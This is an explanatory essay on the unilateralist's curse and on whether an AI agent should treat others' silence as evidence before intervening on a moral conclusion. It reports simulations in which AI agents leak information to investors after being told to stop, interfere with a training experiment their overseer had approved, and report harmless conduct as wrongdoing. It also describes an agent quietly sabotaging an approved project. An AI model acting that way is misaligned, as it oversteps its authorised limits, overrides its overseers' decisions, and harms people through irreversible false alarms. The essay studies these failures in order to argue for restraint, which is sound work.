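# Treating others' restraint as evidence before an AI acts on a moral conclusion

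## The unilateralist's curse and the principle of conformity

The unilateralist's curse arises in groups where any one member can take a consequential step without the others' consent. Even if everyone means well, some members will overestimate the step's value, and one of them is enough to make it happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and proposed that members of such a group become less willing to act alone. Their examples concern scientists, governments and magazines. The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision and sometimes come across things that look wrong.

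Suppose an AI agent is closing a company's accounts and finds a payment that looks like theft. Three managers have had access to the same records, and none has acted. The agent could report the payment by email to the shareholders or the police. Should the managers' inaction make the agent less confident that it ought to report it?

Alerting outsiders would be an intervention, meaning an act that the agent takes on its own moral judgement without its task or instructions calling for it. The managers' inaction is restraint, whatever the reason for it. They may have looked into the payment and found it legitimate, never opened the file, or shared the money. Restraint is informed when the agent knows that a person saw the relevant evidence and decided not to act. In the accounts case, the agent knows only that the managers could have looked.

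Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran a simulation much like this. They put AI agents on the laptop of a fictional founder who was dissolving his startup. The files showed a $35,000 transfer to the founder, labeled a consulting fee, and a lawyer's instruction to send investors no figures until she had approved them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways. In one run it sent investors the founder's unapproved figure and later replaced the line about the transfer with a generic reserve. In another it passed facts from the founder's files to the lawyer and then, after the founder had told it to stop taking actions, warned the investors not to rely on the notice. Lynch and colleagues accept that the motive for the leak was ethical. They still count it as a failure, because the agent could not take the warning back and might have been mistaken about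 its user's guilt. They would prefer that the agent refuse further help.

### How the curse works

In the mathematical model behind the curse, N agents can each take some step alone. No agent knows the step's true value V*, which covers its effects on everyone. Each agent has only an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error that is independent of the other agents' errors. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero.

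Now let the step be harmful, so that V* is negative. An agent acts wrongly when its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. Call the chance of this p. The chance that one agent holds back is 1 − p, and the chance that all N hold back is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues work through the case V* = −1 with errors that follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one). In the accounts case, this could mean that the payment was innocent (the company was repaying a loan from the director, say) and that a false alarm would do about as much harm as the size of a typical error in judging such matters. An agent then wrongly raises the alarm if its error exceeds 1, which has a probability of about 16%. The three managers could also raise the alarm, and if all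 four agents act on their own estimates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49.9%, slightly below the 50% that Bostrom and colleagues say it passes at four agents. With five agents, the chance is 58%.

The errors do not cancel out, even though overestimates and underestimates are equally common. The table compares the harmful step with a beneficial one of the same size, using the same formula.

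| Agents able to act alone | Chance that at least one takes a harmful step (V* = −1) | Chance that nobody takes a beneficial step (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82.2% | under 0.001% |

A group misses a good step only if every member undervalues it, but it takes a bad step if just one member overvalues it. Adding agents therefore makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance of a wrongful act approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, unless the act is so harmful that no possible error could make it look good.

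Some historical cases fit the unilateralist's curse better than others. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed that others were finding the same thing, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. The harm is clearer in the case of Thomas Austin, the grazier who brought a couple of dozen wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but his case fits the curse less well. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but Bostrom and colleagues give no sign that any of them had considered it and decided against it. People who never thought of importing rabbits had made no judgement that Austin could have learned from.

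### Good motives and the winner's curse

The curse arises in the formula even though every agent wants to act only if the act would do good, and none has a bias towards action. An AI developer could therefore give its agents excellent values and still face the curse if they sometimes misjudge the facts or the stakes.

Better judgement reduces the risk. If the errors in the accounts case were half as large, the chance of a false alarm from one of the four would fall from 49.9% to 8.8%. But adding more agents can undo this gain, and with 31 such agents the risk is above 50%. A pessimistic bias, meaning a built-in reluctance to intervene, can also help. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in their 2013 working paper that such a bias can offset the curse in some intermediate cases, although the risk still rises with the number of agents as long as a large enough error remains possible.

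The winner's curse in auction theory is closely related to this problem. Several bidders estimate the value of the same item, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, and the winner overpays. Suppose the item is worth 10 and five bidders each bid their estimate, with independent standard normal errors. The winning bid will average about 11.2. Winning is therefore a sign of having overestimated, even for a careful bidder.

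An agent that acts alone is in the same position as the winning bidder in an auction, except that it wants to benefit everyone rather than get a bargain for itself. Bidders who understand the winner's curse bid less than their own estimate of an item's value, and an agent can likewise require a higher estimate of an action's value before it acts.

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, holds that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that its members judge independently and are right more often than not. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in a sense, the obverse of that theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate of an action's value becomes more accurate, but its highest estimate becomes more exaggerated, and when any member can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts.

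### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues call their remedy the principle of conformity. Under this principle, when any member of a group can take an action on their own, someone acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, though they may still do it. The reduction should be large enough that the curse could be expected to disappear if everyone followed the same rule.

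For the four potential whistleblowers in the accounts case to be no more likely as a group to raise a false alarm than a single agent, each would have to cut its own chance of raising one from 16% to about 4%. This is only one possible benchmark, and it doesn't count the thefts that more cautious agents would fail to report, but it shows that a little extra hesitation would not be enough.

The article offers three ways to comply, which its authors call models:

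- Under collective deliberation, the agents share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, in the hope that their disagreement will dissolve.
- Under meta-rationality, each agent adjusts its own belief about the value of the step, allowing for the possibility that it is the most optimistic member of the group.
- Under moral deference, each agent keeps its belief but leaves the decision to the group or to an existing rule, an approach that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought."

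Adjusting one's belief is different from deferring to others. An agent that adjusts its belief comes to think theft less likely, or an alert less worthwhile, while one that defers may remain convinced that the money was stolen and still not write to the police. Treating others' restraint as evidence is a way of adjusting beliefs, but it goes beyond the basic model, in which agents decide without seeing what the others do. In the accounts case, the agent can see that nobody has raised the alarm. If the managers looked and judged for themselves, their silence suggests that their estimates were lower than the agent's.

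The principle also covers spoiling, in which one member blocks something that needs everyone's cooperation. A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council does this when it vetoes a resolution that the others support. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so the most pessimistic member decides and good projects fail too often. An AI agent that quietly disables a project its whole team has approved is a spoiler, and it cannot defend itself by saying that it chose the cautious option.

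Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their principle seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US documents on the Vietnam War. They claim only a prima facie case for conformity, which is strongest where people are not already held back by a habit of deference.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

People disagree about whether an AI agent should ever intervene. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* starts from human examples, such as a lorry driver who stops at a car crash or an employee at a social media company who tells the leadership about bullying on its platform. It asks whether AI should show the same initiative, and notes that many people would rather have AI that is simply steerable. OpenAI's published rules for its models restrict whistleblowing, and Lynch and colleagues quote them as ruling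 out "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality." An agent has little left to decide where its developer enforces such a rule, so the principle of conformity matters most for agents that are given some discretion or that act on their own judgment without permission.

Developers can run many copies of one AI model, and the copies don't always make the same decision. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an agent at an AI company had objected to a training experiment, the project lead had overruled the agent, and the experiment was about to start. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 interfered with the experiment without permission in 2 of its 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7, Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 19.

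If ten copies of a model that interferes in two of 20 runs faced the same decision and chose independently, the chance that at least one would interfere would be about 65%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because two in 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%, Lynch and colleagues looked for settings that provoke failures, and copies of one model are unlikely to be fully independent.

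Copies can also multiply errors when each one handles a different case. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an innocent payment that looks like theft, and an alert about it would have a value of −1. If one agent at each company acts on its own estimate, about 159 companies will suffer a false alarm. If three managers at each company also act on their own estimates, the number rises to about 499. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* argues that traits such as how obedient or altruistic AI systems are will have a big effect on society. Readiness to intervene is also a trait, and a developer sets it for many copies at once.

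An agent may also know little about the situation it is judging. When Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests AI models in simulated situations, it reported an experiment on whistleblowing. The researchers gave models routine office tasks and buried signs of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario plainly described as harmless, such as a company releasing clean water into the sea or adding sugar to sweets. Anthropic concluded that whistleblowing is not generally appropriate for current systems, partly because they "often see only limited or skewed information about their situations." In terms of the curse, limited information means larger errors and a higher p. In the accounts case, a manager may remember the board meeting that approved the payment, while the agent has only the ledger and perhaps a folder of emails.

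Agents are also fast. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. An agent can find a payment, form a view of it and write to every investor before a manager has read the first message. The GPT-5.5 agent that warned investors did so while the founder was away. Speed removes the delay in which somebody might have supplied the missing fact. It also weakens the evidence from restraint, because an agent can infer very little from people's inaction when they have had only an hour to react.

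### Whose restraint might count

An agent that asks why nobody else has acted needs to know which others it means. Three groups matter, and their inaction can have quite different causes.

Overseers are those with authority over the agent, such as its user, the company that deploys it and its developer. The three managers are overseers if they can give the agent instructions. Overseers often have context that the agent lacks, and they can tell it to stop, but they may also be the wrongdoers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Claude told Anthropic's leadership that a new model appeared to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Although this was informed restraint by an overseer, Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her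 on whistleblowing. Claude may have given the executive's judgement too little weight, or it may have taken the rejection as a further sign of guilt. The Petri experiment partly fits the second reading, since models reported wrongdoing less when the leadership had no part in it.

Peers are other AI agents that face the same decision, including copies of the same model. If the company had five agents working on its accounts and four had seen the payment and done nothing, the fifth would have some reason to doubt its own judgement. But the formula assumes that judgements are independent, and agents with the same training may well miss the same thing. Their instructions may also forbid them to intervene, in which case their silence is no evidence of what they thought of the payment.

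The remaining group is other capable actors, who could intervene but have no authority over the agent, such as an outside accountant, the company's bank, or a former employee with copies of the files. They don't need permission from anyone inside the company and may have less to lose by speaking up. So an accountant's decision to let the payment pass after examining it is better evidence of innocence than the same decision by a manager who reports to the director. But the agent will seldom know whether the accountant examined the payment.

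## What it takes for others' inaction to be evidence

The managers' silence counts against intervening only if they would have been less likely to stay silent about a theft than about an innocent payment. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, puts a number on that comparison. It works with odds, so a confidence of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1. The agent multiplies the odds that intervention is warranted by a likelihood ratio:

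P(nobody acted, if intervention is warranted) / P(nobody acted, if intervention is unwarranted).

A ratio below 1 lowers the agent's confidence, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, illustrate a ratio of 1 with Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Nobody would have seen the teapot even if it existed, so the lack of sightings is no evidence either way.

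### Three silent managers

Suppose that before considering the managers, the agent is 80% confident that it ought to report the payment. Each manager has examined the records and judged them independently, and has a 50% chance of raising the alarm if that is warranted and a 5% chance if it is not. These numbers are invented to illustrate the method.

If an alarm is warranted, the chance that all three managers stay silent is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If it is unwarranted, the chance is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.857. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.146. The odds that an alarm is warranted fall from 4 to 0.58, so the agent's confidence falls from 80% to about 37%. If a false alarm would do as much harm as a justified one would do good, the agent should report only when its confidence is above 50%, so the managers' silence changes its decision.

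Other assumptions about the managers give very different answers.

| What the agent assumes about the managers | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after their silence |
|---|---|---|
| All three examined the records | 0.15 | 37% |
| All three examined the records, but each would report a theft with a probability of only 20% | 0.60 | 70% |
| Each had a one in five chance of having seen the records | 0.75 | 75% |
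| All three would protect the director whatever the payment was | 1 | 80% |
| If it was theft, all three shared the money | 1.17 | 82% |

In the third row, managers who have not seen the records never act, so the chance that any given manager raises the alarm drops to 10% if it is warranted and 1% if it is not. Silence is likely either way, and the agent's confidence falls by only five points. In the fourth row, the managers are complicit and would never act, so their silence carries no information. In the last row, guilty managers would certainly keep quiet about a theft, while honest ones might occasionally query an innocent payment. Silence is therefore slightly more likely if there was a theft, and it makes the agent a little more suspicious.

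An agent has to arrive at the starting figure of 80% without considering the managers' silence. If it reached 80% partly because nobody had complained, applying the ratio would count the same silence twice.

Silence is also weaker evidence than action. With the numbers above, one manager who raised the alarm would multiply the odds by ten (0.5 divided by 0.05), while one who examined the records and kept quiet would only about halve them. The gap widens when the managers may not have looked at the records. If a manager has a one in five chance of having seen them, raising the alarm still multiplies the odds by ten, but silence cuts them by only 9%.

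### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

Stephens (2011) argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that, contrary to the familiar motto, absence of evidence is evidence of absence in many ordinary cases. Sherlock Holmes notices that a dog did not bark and infers that the intruder was no stranger. Someone who finds no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin has reason to think that no bear has visited lately. If a person is more likely to find a sign when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, then looking for the sign and not finding it makes the hypothesis less likely. The argument does not show how much less likely, and the difference may be tiny.

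Stephens also describes two ways the inference can fail, and both can arise in the accounts case. First, nobody may have looked. A person who never looks at the snow will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Likewise, an agent that has not checked for earlier complaints about the payment learns nothing from being unaware of any. Second, someone may have removed the evidence. A person who knows that a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks should expect clean snow either way. In the same way, a complicit manager could delete colleagues' questions about the payment, so that the agent finds none in its inbox.

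The philosopher Elliott Sober also treated the motto probabilistically, in a 2009 paper that focuses on the search for fossils of intermediate species. His example helps explain why action can be much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose that, if an intermediate species existed, people would have had a 1% chance of finding a fossil of it by now. Finding one would settle the matter. Failing to find one has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, so it is only very weak evidence against the species' existence. In some companies, the chance that anyone would report wrongdoing may be nearly as low, and there an agent should give very little weight to the fact that nobody has come forward.

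Historians face a similar problem when they infer from a writer's silence that an event never happened. In *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, Milstead explains a test by the philosopher Timothy McGrew. It multiplies the probabilities that the writer would have noticed the event if it had happened, that a writer who noticed it would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived. If each is 0.9, the chance of having a record today is 73%, and the lack of one raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is about two thirds, the chance of a record is only 30%, and the same silence raises the probability to less than 60%.

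For the accounts agent, the corresponding steps are that a manager would have seen the payment, that the manager would have acted on it, and that the agent would know about the action. An agent might find each step fairly likely and still be wrong to expect all of them together. Milstead also considers second-hand silence, where one ancient writer doesn't mention that another mentioned something. This doubles the steps to six, and if each has a probability of 0.6, the silence barely changes an initial probability of 50%. An agent is in much the same position if its only evidence that no manager has complained is that an assistant's summary of the managers' emails doesn't mention a complaint.

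### Would the agent have heard?

Philosophers who study testimony have analysed a similar inference, and the title of Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) states it. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, gives the example of a Manhattan office worker who overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses the claim because the major newspapers would have reported it.

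Sanford Goldberg set out five conditions under which such a belief, if true, is reliable enough to count as knowledge. They concern news reports, but an AI agent can apply them to interventions by treating the lack of an alarm from anyone else like the lack of a news report.

| Coverage condition | Question for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Source existence: someone is disposed to report matters of this kind | Who would act on a payment like this? |
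| Reliable coverage: that source reliably uncovers such matters and makes them public | Would they have seen what I have seen, and do they usually act on what they find? |
| Sufficient interval: the source has had enough time | Have they had time to notice, check and act? |
| Silence: the believer has come across no report | Have I looked for signs that somebody acted, and found none? |
| Receptivity: the believer would have come across a report if there had been one | If somebody had acted, would I know? |

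AI agents are prone to fail several of these conditions. An agent that processes payments as they come in may find a suspicious one within minutes, while the managers are asleep and have had no time to act. An agent that can read one folder of a company's records may not know who else reads it, so it can't be sure of coverage. It may also be unable to see the folder where a manager's complaint would be, in which case it isn't receptive. People who report wrongdoing often do so in confidence, to a lawyer or a hotline, and an agent that starts each session without memory of the last may not even know what it reported itself. In Lynch and colleagues' simulation of the dissolving startup, the agent was reading files on the founder's own laptop. The investors presumably could not open them, so the lack of complaints from them would have been no evidence that the transfer was proper.

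An agent meets the conditions more easily when it reads old public records. Suppose it finds an odd payment in a listed company's annual report from ten years ago. Auditors signed the report, analysts and journalists had a motive to study it, and a scandal would have left traces the agent can search for. If it searches and finds none, it has good reason to suspect it has misunderstood the payment.

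Coverage also depends on the subject. Bayruns García describes a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit who hears from a colleague that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks the Detroit Free Press would have reported it if it were true. The claim is true, but the newspaper has not reported it because racial injustice makes such reports less likely to be written and to reach people like him. He reasons as the Manhattan office worker does, but about a kind of wrong that his sources do not cover well. A company's managers might similarly notice every missing invoice but overlook the mistreatment of a subcontractor's cleaners. An agent would be mistaken to give the managers' silence equal weight on both subjects.

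Goldberg does not require people to verify all five conditions every time. As Bayruns García describes Goldberg's view, a belief can be justified, even if it turns out to be false, when the person holding it is sensitive to the institutions and practices that make the conditions likely to hold. Someone who has worked at a company for ten years knows that the auditors come every March and that one of the managers reads everything. An agent that began work on the accounts this morning has only a general idea of how companies operate, so it should be less sure what the silence means.

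Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, merge the first three conditions into one. In their version, a source can be anything that tracks the facts and makes evidence available, not only a person who investigates and reports. Fraud detection software that scans every payment is then a source, and its failure to flag the transfer could count as evidence. They agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that the evidence must spread beyond whoever first picks it up, so a bookkeeper who noticed the payment and told nobody provides no coverage.

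Pedersen and Kallestrup's main result is stronger than Stephens's. Suppose that for a high proportion of claims in some field, a person who relies on a source has evidence for a claim if and only if it is true. If the person has no evidence that a payment was theft, then it was not theft. Since it is true that the payment was not theft, the person must, by the same assumption, have evidence for that too. They conclude that where coverage is this good, lacking enough evidence to justify believing a claim is itself enough evidence to justify believing the opposite.

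Few workplaces come close to that standard, and even fairly good coverage may not justify such a firm conclusion when the agent has evidence of its own. If all three managers examined the records, the chance that at least one would report a theft is 87.5%. Yet an agent that took their silence as proof of innocence would be wrong 37% of the time, because it started with strong reasons to suspect theft. The accounts agent has to weigh the managers' silence against what the ledger shows, while the Manhattan office worker had only an overheard remark to weigh against the newspapers' silence.

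### Time and unseen decisions

Even an agent that has searched thoroughly may not know whether anyone faced the decision before it did. Economists have studied this problem in investment. In the model in *Biased Social Learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2012), people come across an investment opportunity at random times. Each has some private information about it and can see earlier investments but not earlier refusals. If nobody has invested, earlier people may have declined, or there may have been no earlier people. The longer the opportunity has existed, the more likely it is that somebody considered it and declined.

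A simplified version of their formula shows how much time matters in the accounts case. Suppose people who could raise the alarm open the file at random, on average one a week, and each raises it with the probabilities used before, 50% if it is warranted and 5% if it is not. After t weeks of silence, the likelihood ratio is e^(−0.45t). An agent that starts at 80% should still be there after an hour, but should be at 72% after one week, 40% after four weeks and 10% after eight.

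This calculation assumes that each person ignores the silence of those who came before. In Herrera and Hörner's model, people take that silence into account and become harder to persuade over time, so prolonged silence carries less information than the simple formula implies. Herrera and Hörner suggest that good projects may go unfunded because everyone who thinks of them assumes someone must have already tried them. An agent that is the first to discover a theft could make the same mistake.

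People seem to read too much into decisions they cannot see. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck ran an experiment with 195 participants at University College London. In each round, a computer made a project good or bad with equal probability and gave every participant a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Participants were in groups of 3, 10 or 19 and decided in a random order whether to invest. They knew how many people had invested before them, but not how many had declined or their own place in the order.

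A good signal alone makes the project 70% likely to be good. If a participant with a good signal sees no investments, this falls to about 60% in groups of 3 and to just over 50% in groups of 10 and 19. It never drops below 50%, because the participant may be first in line. Cavatorta and colleagues prove that investing is the best choice in this situation, whatever strategy the other participants follow. Yet participants invested in only 71% of such cases in groups of 3, 46% in groups of 10 and 41% in groups of 19.

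In the larger groups this mistake cost participants almost nothing, since the odds were nearly even, and some of it could have been random error. Cavatorta and colleagues checked this with a statistical model that allows for error and for how the other participants actually behaved, and still found that people inferred too much from the lack of investments. The proof depends on the participant not knowing whether anyone has gone before. If the accounts agent knows that all three managers have examined the payment, it knows it isn't the first to look, and their silence can rightly outweigh its own judgement, as it did in the first calculation.

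### Reasons for doing nothing

Inaction has many causes, and only some of them have anything to do with whether intervention is warranted. In the accounts case the managers might have done nothing for any of these reasons:

- They judged intervention unwarranted. This counts against reporting the payment, especially if they saw everything that the agent has seen.
- They were unaware of the payment. Their silence then has no bearing on it.
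- They were unable to act, perhaps because they had no proof, no access to anyone who could investigate or, in the case of AI agents, no permission. Their silence also has no bearing on the payment.
- They were afraid of losing their jobs or of being sued. They may have privately agreed with the agent, and if the director punishes questions only when there is something to hide, their fear is a small sign of guilt.
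- They were complicit. Their silence is then worthless as evidence of innocence, and discovering their part in the theft would confirm the agent's suspicion.
- They were waiting for somebody else to act, which people do even when they agree that something is wrong.
- They were already acting out of the agent's sight. This makes an intervention by the agent redundant, not wrong.

The agent rarely knows which of these is true, but it can weigh them by their probability. Suppose it thinks that, if the payment was theft, there is a 30% chance that all three managers were in on it, and that otherwise they are honest and have examined the records. The chance of silence after a theft is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125, or about 39%, instead of 12.5%. The agent's confidence falls from 80% to 64% rather than to 37%, so a moderate suspicion of complicity removes more than half of the effect of the managers'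 silence.

A manager's motives are often easier to judge than a manager's opinion of the payment. Young and colleagues model silence as a conflict between what people want others to believe and their reluctance to say something false. If someone would gain from making a claim but does not, a likely explanation is that they believe it is false. Another is that they know nothing about the matter, which weakens the inference.

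To see whether people reason in this way, Young and colleagues asked 325 British participants to read short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about the government's tax reforms. Participants took the silence as a sign that the politician would not have liked to give the answer. They drew this inference more strongly when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member with no role in finance, and when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than from a journalist in the street. The model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers across the eight versions of the story.

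The experiment concerns how people actually reason, but the same logic applies to the accounts. Suppose one of the managers wants the director's job and has examined the payment. This rival might have a 90% chance of reporting a real theft and a 20% chance of reporting an innocent payment, out of malice or hope of getting the job. The rival's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and alone lowers the agent's confidence from 80% to 33%, slightly more than the silence of the three ordinary managers combined. If the manager is instead the director's friend, with a 10% chance of reporting a theft and a 2% chance of reporting an innocent payment, the manager's silence lowers the agent's confidence only to 79%.

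Fear matters most when people are silent in front of somebody with power over them. If the director mentioned the payment at a meeting and nobody objected, the minutes might look like a record of agreement. Goldberg has argued that people in a conversation may by default take a listener's silence as acceptance, though other evidence can override this presumption. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, replies that this view does not fit the actual world, where people in subordinate positions may be unable to object safely. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, adds cases, not covered by Goldberg's exceptions, in which silence expresses dissent. An agent reading the minutes cannot observe the mood of the meeting, so it has even less reason than the people present to treat the managers' silence as consent.

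When somebody has already acted in secret, the agent has to ask separately whether the payment was theft and whether another report would do any good. If the agent expects to hear of only half the alarms managers raise, the silence of three managers who have examined the records lowers its confidence in theft to 65% instead of 37%. But the secrecy also makes it more likely that the police or the auditors already know. A second report might then add nothing, and an email to the shareholders could alert the director while investigators are still collecting evidence.

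## Disagreement about the facts and disagreement about right and wrong

The agent's conclusion that it ought to tell the shareholders or the police depends on three claims. The factual claim is that the payment was theft. The moral claim is that a theft of this kind justifies telling outsiders. The third claim is a prediction that telling them would do more good than harm. If any of these is false, the agent should not send the email.

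Managers who kept quiet after studying the records may reject any of the three claims. One may know that the company was repaying a loan from the director. Another may agree that the director stole the money but think that employees owe the company enough loyalty to deal with it internally. A third may think the shareholders have a right to know but expect the news to alarm the bank and ruin the company before anyone recovers any money.

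### What silence does to each claim

Suppose 100 cases look to the agent just like this one. All three claims are true in 80 of them, matching the starting confidence of 80% used earlier. In 10 the payment was innocent, in 5 it was theft but not the kind that justifies telling outsiders, and in 5 telling them would backfire. As before, three managers have examined the records, and each alerts outsiders with a probability of 50% if that is warranted and 5% if it is not. These numbers are invented too.

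| Situation | Cases out of 100 | Cases in which all three managers stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims are true | 80 | 10.0 |
| The payment was innocent | 10 | 8.6 |
| It was theft, but telling outsiders is not justified | 5 | 4.3 |
| It was theft and telling is justified, but it would backfire | 5 | 4.3 |

The managers stay silent in about 27 cases, and intervention is warranted in 10 of those, or 37%, the same figure as before. But the payment was theft in about two thirds of the 27, so the agent's confidence in theft falls only from 90% to 68%. The agent can still think the director is probably a thief and decide not to write to the police.

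Sometimes the agent can find out which claim the managers reject. Suppose it finds an email in which they agree that the director stole the money, and the agent treats the theft as settled. That rules out the cases in which the director is innocent, and intervention is warranted in 10 of the remaining 18.6, or 54%. This is just above the 50% threshold for reporting used earlier. The disagreement is now about loyalty and consequences. The managers probably know more than the agent about how the bank would react, so the agent has an ordinary reason to give weight to their predictions. Philosophers disagree about whether it should give any weight to their view of loyalty.

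### Moral deference

Moral deference means adopting another person's moral view because that person holds it. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath explained the two main kinds in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. Deference is impure when the other person simply has more non-moral information. For example, a student might accept a history lecturer's opinion about which Nazi was the worst because the lecturer knows more about what each of them did. Deference is pure when both people have the same information but one defers because the other seems to have better moral judgement. McGrath imagines a man who can see nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is immoral because his wife told him so. His vegetarianism seems odd, although nobody would find it strange if he took her word on which way to turn the car.

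Much of what the agent could learn from the managers would come through impure deference. Davia and Palmira's *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a teacher grading a paper by a student who has disrupted the class all semester. Worried about being too harsh, the teacher asks a colleague what the paper deserves and gives it that grade. The colleague has no special moral insight but has less reason to be annoyed. An agent instructed to look for fraud may similarly overrate the seriousness of what it finds, and it can sensibly rely on a manager with a more detached view. Deference is pure only when the agent and the managers know the same facts and are equally free of bias. Davia and Palmira argue that pure deference seems suspicious because it means deferring to an equal, which is suspicious on other subjects too.

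Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, sets out a fuller case against pure deference. She argues that people should aim for moral understanding rather than just true moral beliefs. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong, and give the reasons when told that it is wrong. They can do the same for similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice and usually don't gain them by being told the answer. Unlike an agent that had copied the managers' verdict, an agent that understood why this theft justified telling outsiders could also judge a case in which the director had repaid the money before anyone lost by it.

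Hills also connects understanding with moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so the act lacks moral worth. Taking advice is different, because a person who assesses it critically uses their own understanding.

The argument from moral worth has limited force in the accounts case. Whether the agent decides correctly affects the director and the shareholders more than whether it deserves credit for the decision. The argument about similar cases matters more, since an agent will handle many payments, including some that no manager has ever considered.

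Hills accepts some exceptions. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. When women he knows call someone sexist and he can't see why, he should take their word for it. Hills concludes that trusting moral testimony is rarely what a virtuous person would do, but that for some people it is the better course. Some AI models, such as those that tried to report harmless conduct in Anthropic's Petri experiment, seem to be in Peter's position. A model with that record has good reason to doubt its own judgment about what to report.

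McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that she never meant to condemn moral deference, though she is often counted among its opponents. She thinks that people can gain moral knowledge by deferring, and that everyone should accept that deferring is sometimes right. Her difficulty is with identifying whom to trust. Anyone can check a weather app by looking outside, without knowing any meteorology. Someone deciding which of two disagreeing moral philosophers is more reliable has no comparable check, because they have to use their own moral judgement.

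The accounts agent will therefore find the managers' silence hardest to interpret on the moral claim. It could check whether payments they approved in the past turned out to be sound, or whether their predictions about the bank came true. It has no such record of whether they were right about loyalty, so it has little basis for estimating how much more likely they would be to stay silent if loyalty did come first than if it didn't.

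### The defence of moral deference

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required, not just permissible. His argument starts from a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If somebody else is more likely to be right about a moral question, a person who insists on deciding alone runs a greater risk of wronging others than one who defers.

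Enoch agrees that deference seems fishy and explains this by the emotions that often go with moral judgements. People direct those emotions at the particular thing that is good or bad, such as the shareholders' loss, rather than at the bare fact that something wrong happened. Someone who relies on an expert's word may have only that fact to respond to.

The accounts agent has a duty to reduce the risk of wronging people, and it could wrong an innocent director by sending the email or the shareholders by staying silent. Enoch's argument supports following the managers only if they are better judges of such moral questions than the agent is, and that isn't obvious, since all three report to the director.

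Other replies to the critics are more modest. Richard Chappell, in *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), accepts that moral understanding is valuable but argues that this shows only that people shouldn't settle for being told. They can accept reliable testimony and then work out the reasons, which the testimony may even help them do. Jonathan Matheson, in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, observes that deference seems perfectly appropriate in etiquette and logic. Those subjects also concern what people ought to do or think, so that cannot be the problem with moral deference.

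Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. As Hills reports the argument, some standard examples seem odd because the people in them don't know whether it is wrong to kill the innocent. Their ignorance is disturbing, but given that ignorance, they are right to ask. Jones and Schroeter (2014) add that refusing even limited deference, combined with too much self-trust, can derail people's attempts to deliberate together.

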